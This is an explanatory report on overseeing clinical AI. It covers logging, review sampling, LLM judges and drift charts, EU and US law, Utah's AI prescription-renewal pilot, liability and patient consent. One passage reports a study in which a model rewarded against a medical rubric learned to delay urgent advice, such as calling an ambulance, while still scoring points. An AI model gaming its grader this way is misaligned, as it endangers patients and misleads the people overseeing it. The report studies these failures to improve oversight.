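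In this case, the clinical owner first suspends the score and makes sure the man's team knows about the error. The engineer saves the score, its inputs and the software version, then searches for everyone else whose score fell that night, and nurses phone those patients. The owner tells the developer what happened, and the panel decides what must change before the score is used again.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that patients as well as frontline staff have an accessible way to report problems, and that hospitals also monitor near misses. A near miss can reveal a fault before anyone is harmed, as when a nurse spots the missing code. But if the reporting form takes 20 minutes, she may just correct her own list and not report the fault.

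The engineer can do this search only if the system keeps a record of each use. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes such a log for a tool that searches and summarises patient records. Staff could write reusable tasks for the tool, and the log kept every response with its sources and any feedback. The health system could therefore recheck outputs after a model change and identify the users affected by a fault.

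Users ran 752 of these tasks 15,322 times, but only two tasks completed central review for system-wide use. The paper recommends letting staff write tasks freely and reviewing them more closely as more people use them. That seems practical, but a rarely used task can still do serious harm, and the follow-up covered only 29 days after the system-wide launch.

### Reviewing before or after the action

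When clinicians review the AI's outputs, the clinic can learn from what they do with each one. Poursoltan and colleagues list acceptances, edits, overrides and review time as useful data. The clinic can't tell from these measures alone whether the review works.

An edit doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. In a study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements. Someone has to check the record to decide who was right. For written notes, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians routinely write or dictate a brief version of about one note in 20 before they read the AI's draft. Comparing the two can reveal omissions.

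With a human on the loop, the software acts before anyone reviews its work, so the clinic needs to know whether people find errors in time to correct them. An audit every Friday is too late to help a patient whose wrongly booked appointment was on Thursday. The clinic should record how many errors it finds, how long corrections take, and how much work they create.

The clinic also has to check the cases that the software did not pass to a person. Suppose the software handles 1,000 follow-up bookings a week. It passes 50 to a nurse, who finds that eight needed her attention, and makes the other 950 itself. The clinic checks a random 200 of those 950 and finds two that should have gone to her. This suggests that the software missed nine or ten in total and passed on fewer than half of the bookings that needed a person. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate. The true number missed could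 plausibly be from two to about 30, but several weeks of checks would narrow the range.

Reviewing every conversation is rarely practical. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions, warns that clinicians who review every message will tire and make mistakes, while occasional unplanned checks will miss important failures. It advises therapists to ask how the provider selects conversations for review and what has changed as a result. Reviews make the system safer only if their findings change the AI's responses or the threshold for calling in a person.

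### When evaluation changes the system

Acting on a risk score changes the outcomes that people later use to judge it. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a perspective posted in November, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue that with language models, judging can change the system itself. They discuss language models used as graders, which they call AI judges.

Clinicians can use a judge's scores as information while reviewing the same cases. A team can also use the scores to decide which comments a clinician sees or which prompt (the standing instructions to the model) goes live, and a developer can train the model on them. In the last three uses, the judge affects patients' care, and the system it grades can pick up its blind spots.

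Their example is software that writes up consultations. A doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if his chest pain returns, and the note leaves this out. If the judge's rubric has no question about follow-up instructions, the note can still pass. Suppose the team then tries several prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one. If that prompt produces shorter, tidier notes with fewer follow-up instructions, fewer patients will have the warning in their notes, even though the quality score has risen.

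Adding a question about completeness may not be enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs could barely tell an intact note from one with a fact removed, even when instructed to check completeness. Judges did better when they compared the note with each fact in the transcript. In another study, of decision support for children, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

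Some evidence also suggests that systems learn to exploit the criteria used to judge them. In one study, developers rewarded a model for each item it satisfied on a medical rubric. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and recover the points by adding other advice. Judged against physicians' criteria that the developers had held back, its answers were less appropriate after training than before. The study did not measure harm to patients, so the size of the danger in real care is unknown.

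The remedy is to test each change with evidence that did not come from the judge. Clinicians compare the new version with the old one on cases that nobody used during development, without knowing which version wrote which answer. Once the team revises the system in response to those results, it needs new cases, because the old ones no longer provide an independent test. This is a lot of work for a small wording change, and Abou Mrad and colleagues accept lighter checks where the risk is low and the change is easy to reverse. The same care seems wise with a human grader, because a team that keeps revising a prompt to satisfy one physician will also reproduce that physician's oversights.

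After launch, both the system and the judge can change. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge on a CUSUM chart, which adds up small departures from the expected rate. Suppose clinicians usually disagree with 5% of the judge's verdicts, and the team wants to know quickly if this doubles to 10%. Each disagreement adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to a running total, and each agreement adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.05. The total is never allowed to fall below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it reaches 3.

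If the rate has doubled, the alarm comes after about 110 checked comments on average. If the rate has not changed, a false alarm comes about once in 1,250 checked comments. A clinic that checks 20 comments a week would detect a doubling in five or six weeks on average and have a false alarm about every 14 months.

The alarm doesn't show what changed. The team can have the judge regrade a fixed set of old comments, and if the grades differ, the judge has probably changed. If they don't, clinicians need to read recent comments to find out whether the system or the mix of patients is responsible.

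The team should also decide in advance when to return to the previous version, even if the judge rates the new one higher. It also needs a separate plan for switching off the judge. If the judge has been holding back unsafe comments, they will start to reach clinicians as soon as it stops, so the team should test the replacement safeguard before launch.

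## Legal duties, responsibility and patients' rights

The law requires, or will soon require, some parts of a monitoring plan, and the rest are good practice. It also affects who pays when a patient is harmed and what a clinic must tell the people whose records it searches. The rules differ between countries, and several changed during 2026.

### Oversight duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical software usually becomes high-risk through medical-device law. If a maker intends its software to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the Medical Device Regulation generally requires an independent body to assess it before sale. An AI medical device that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act, and one assessment can cover both laws. A heart-check score or a note reviewer sold in the EU would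 probably be high-risk, while software that only books appointments probably would not.

Article 14 of the Act applies to makers. They must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. A deployer must:

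- use the system according to the maker's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure the input data suit the system's purpose, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the maker and the authorities if it may be dangerous
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months

A hospital that names a doctor as overseer but gives her no time for the job would struggle to show that it provided the necessary support. Six months of logs is also a short record for a score that predicts admissions over a year.

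These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for "standalone" systems listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A risk score that is a medical device comes under Annex I and the 2028 date, even if it is sold as software by itself and so sounds "standalone". Annex III covers only a few uses in health care, such as triage of emergency patients and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health services.

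The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) lists a new relief mechanism for particular sectors, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly. Cost is one reason for the pressure to relax the rules: Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, cite an estimate that compliance could cost €29,277 a year for one AI system, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. They recommend matching human oversight to the harm an error could do. In the meantime, medical-device law still applies, and so does the AI Act's existing duty on AI literacy, which concerns whether staff understand the systems they use.

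### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation in the United States

In the US, whether the FDA regulates decision support software depends partly on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. A 2016 law excludes some of this software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on that exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

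To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must support or give recommendations to health professionals, and it must let them independently review the basis for each recommendation. Under the statute, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the maker must not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

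According to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown. The FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. A doctor can read all this when planning next month's blood test but may not have time when treating sepsis.

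The new guidance relaxes one requirement, that software offer a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions. Covington (2026), another law firm, notes that the guidance does not address AI or tools for patients. AI makes the fourth condition harder to apply, because a language model can write a plausible justification that does not reflect how it arrived at its advice.

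The condition also concerns what a clinician is able to review, but clinicians still miss many errors in outputs they can review. A product that qualifies for the exclusion reaches the clinic without FDA review, so it depends more heavily on the clinician's check. A panel should ask the maker in writing whether its product is a device and, if it isn't, how it meets the fourth condition.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including most US hospitals. A 2024 federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", from AI systems to paper flowcharts. From May 2025, the rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

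The rule does not forbid these inputs. A US clinic could use the heart-check score, which includes age and sex, but would have to identify it and consider the risk of discrimination. Checking inputs is not enough, however. It would have missed the algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness, because that algorithm did not use race. The general ban also covers results, and the hospital would have had to compare how ill Black and White patients with the same score were.

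### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than most places in allowing software to act without a clinician's approval. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI service. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

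The AI may renew only listed drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It must ask about side effects, check allergies and drug interactions, and pass complicated cases to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy (human in the loop). In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI has issued it, and in the third, clinicians check only a random sample (both human on the loop).

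Official sources confirm that the AI has this permission, but they do not show that it has used it. About three months after launch, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in the first phase. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and the company had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside test had found possible weaknesses if users tried to trick the system. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

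Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April objecting to the pilot and asking for its immediate suspension. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. That reason is fair only for the first phase. In the third phase, if one renewal in 500 contained a serious error and clinicians checked 100 a month, a month's sample would contain none 82% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰).

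Another weakness is that the AI may lack the patient's medical history. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Without the record, the AI depends on what the patient remembers, and a patient may not know that her last blood test showed failing kidneys.

In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an AI that writes first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review. A state can waive only its own rules, and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically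 allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### Who answers for harm

The man missed a visit and ended up in hospital because a software update dropped the code for heart failure. He could have claims against several parties, and these claims can overlap.

| Who | Usual legal ground | How it could apply here |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Negligence, meaning care worse than a reasonable colleague would have given | A nurse heard him gasping on the phone and relied on the low score |
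| Clinic or hospital | Its employees' negligence, or its own failures in choosing, testing and maintaining the system | Nobody tested the update, or a manager ignored a report about the missing code |
| Maker | A defective product, or negligent design or warnings | The software treated a missing code as proof of a healthy heart |

Claims against AI makers are about to become easier in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the patient shows that it is likely. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on claims based on fault, so courts still judge whether a doctor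 was negligent under national law.

In the US, courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Makers may also argue that they had to warn only the doctor, who then had to protect the patient. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who reviewed court decisions on medical software in 2024, found few that involved AI. They advise hospitals to review contracts carefully, because a vendor can use one to shift the cost of its errors to the hospital. The panel's lawyer should therefore read the contract before the panel approves the system.

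Under Utah's agreement, the state will not discipline a clinician who relies on the AI only by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients keep every legal remedy they had, including against the company. This division seems sensible because the named prescriber in the third phase may never have seen the renewal.

### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

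With few real cases to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose after receiving advice from an AI, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants did not show similar favour to doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

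Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults a story about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About half the participants sided with the patient if an AI had also missed the bleed, compared with about 73% if the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

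These experiments used short written stories, and participants did not deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. They still suggest that a clinician who overrides an AI takes a legal risk if the patient later does badly, even if the override was reasonable. Doctors who fear that risk could end up ordering a test every time the AI flags something.

The recorded reason for a reasonable override could help to defend it, if that reason is a fact about the patient. The system's error rate on local patients could also help. The clinic should already have both. In the invented network, 85% of the patients flagged by the score would not have been admitted within the year even without a visit, so failing to act on a flag is not in itself evidence of carelessness.

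### Whether the clinician should carry the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails. In 2024, Tom Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI in a similar way.

The argument starts from the idea that blame is fair only if a person could have avoided the mistake. A doctor who has 20 minutes to approve 60 AI-drafted orders has 20 seconds for each, and she may be unable to see which data the software used. The hospital set her workload and the software's maker designed the screen, and both have less reason to improve them if she is liable for mistakes.

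Professional bodies say that physicians cannot hand over responsibility for a patient to AI. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, calls for a "physician in the loop" in its statement on AI, revised in October 2025. Its International Code of Medical Ethics also requires physicians to take responsibility for their individual medical decisions. In the US, the Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that a physician who uses AI is ultimately responsible for that use and should be accountable for resulting harm. The patient needs someone who will explain what happened, and a doctor who could blame the software would have less reason to check it.

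The reply is convincing about care but less so about blame. Doctors rely on blood tests that they cannot repeat. They are at fault if they ignore an absurd potassium result, but they are generally not to blame for a laboratory's hidden mistake if they act on a plausible one. The same distinction would work for AI. The physician in the heart failure case had to respond to the woman's breathlessness, whatever her score, but could not have known whether the maker had trained the model on faulty data.

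Courts can already make this distinction in negligence cases, because they compare a clinician with a reasonable colleague in the same situation. But after a patient dies, an approval that took 20 seconds may look like a considered decision. A clinician who cannot realistically check an output should report this in writing. The clinic should then give her more time, narrow what she has to check, or stop counting her approval as a safeguard.

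The World Medical Association's wording also raises a practical difficulty, because some clinics could not use such systems if every output needed a physician. Most clinicians who use AI Consult in Kenya are clinical officers, and a nurse can approve an eye check. It seems better to require someone qualified for the particular task.

### What patients say they want

A Gallup poll published in November 2026 found that over half of US adults would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Gallup surveyed more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 primary care clinicians. Only 36% of the clinicians thought patients were comfortable with such decisions, about 20 percentage points below the share of patients who said they were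 (Yesil, 2026, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*). Part of the gap may come from wording, if the clinicians were not thinking of decisions that a clinician could review and override.

Respondents to a Gallup poll considered clinician oversight more important than privacy, safety or cost, according to the Taiwanese article *蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026). Their trust in AI to choose drugs or read scans fell sharply without that oversight.

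The Pew Research Center's survey results seem more negative. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. The two results are compatible because "relied on" suggests that the AI decides, while Gallup's question left the final decision to a clinician. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that in Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 47% also expected AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, while 10% expected it to improve them.

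These polls measure how comfortable people are with the idea of a doctor checking AI output, and most respondents have probably never seen how such a check works. A patient who accepts AI because a doctor will check it is relying on a review that may take 20 seconds. A clinic that promises human oversight should therefore be able to say what the clinician looks at and how many errors the review catches.

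### Telling patients, and letting them refuse

In another Pew survey, 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Gleeson (2026) reports in *53% of US adults feel they have no say* that 53% felt they had little or no control over such use.

The law entitles patients to less information about AI than they want. In the EU's AI Act, the duty to inform people (Article 26) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) apply only to systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out most medical devices. Bignami and colleagues therefore overstate the Act's reach when they write that it ensures patients know when AI is used in decisions. Some US states have gone further. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when AI is used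 in their care. California requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.

Doctors also have a general duty to discuss the risks and alternatives that matter to a patient. Whether that includes mentioning AI probably depends on how much it influenced the decision. Few patients would want to hear about every reminder that software drafted, but a patient who is prescribed a tablet for life mainly because of a risk score should know where the score came from. One sentence is usually enough, such as "A computer program estimated this from your records, and I have checked it against what you told me today."

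The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. Where an exception applies, they can usually still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision. The rule doesn't apply if a clinician really makes the decision, but it may apply if the clinician's approval is only a token one. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a clinic that offers nurse visits only to people whose software-generated score is above a threshold. A patient just below the threshold would probably never find out that software had in effect refused her a visit.

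Utah's pilot requires more openness. Before the AI discusses a prescription renewal, the company must tell users that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where to complain. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review at any stage.

A patient can refuse what an AI recommends, but she generally cannot make a clinic switch off software that runs in the background. The clinic can still choose not to use the software for her, but it should then offer her the same check at her next visit. Otherwise, people who distrust the health system, and who may already get less care, would also lose the software's help.

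### Searching the records of people who have not asked for help

The British heart-check study searched the records of about 110,000 people who never received an invitation. Such searches are usually lawful without each patient's consent. The GDPR allows professionals bound by secrecy to use health records for preventive medicine, and US privacy law lets a clinic use its own records for treatment and for improving its patients' health. Under the GDPR, a clinic must still tell patients how it uses their data.

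A clinic can reduce the intrusion by using less information, and the GDPR allows it to process only the data it needs. Now that a short version of the heart-check score works about as well as the earlier one, the longer list of items would be hard to justify. Sending records to a vendor creates another place where they could be leaked or misused, whereas a search inside the clinic's own system reveals little to anyone new. Utah's agreement forbids the company to sell users' data or use them for advertising, even with names removed, and other clinics could copy that clause.

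A risk score is also new information about a person, and it can have consequences that the original records did not. An insurer might ask for it, or a relative might read a text message that mentions stroke. Some people would rather not know their risk. The first message could therefore offer a heart check without stating the risk, and the score could be shared later in a conversation the patient has agreed to.

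A clinic that has calculated a patient's risk score may also have to act on it. If a patient with a high score never receives an invitation and then has a stroke, her family's lawyer can show that the clinic had identified her risk months earlier. Before scoring 10,000 people, a clinic should decide what to do for those with the highest scores, including those who do not reply to an invitation.
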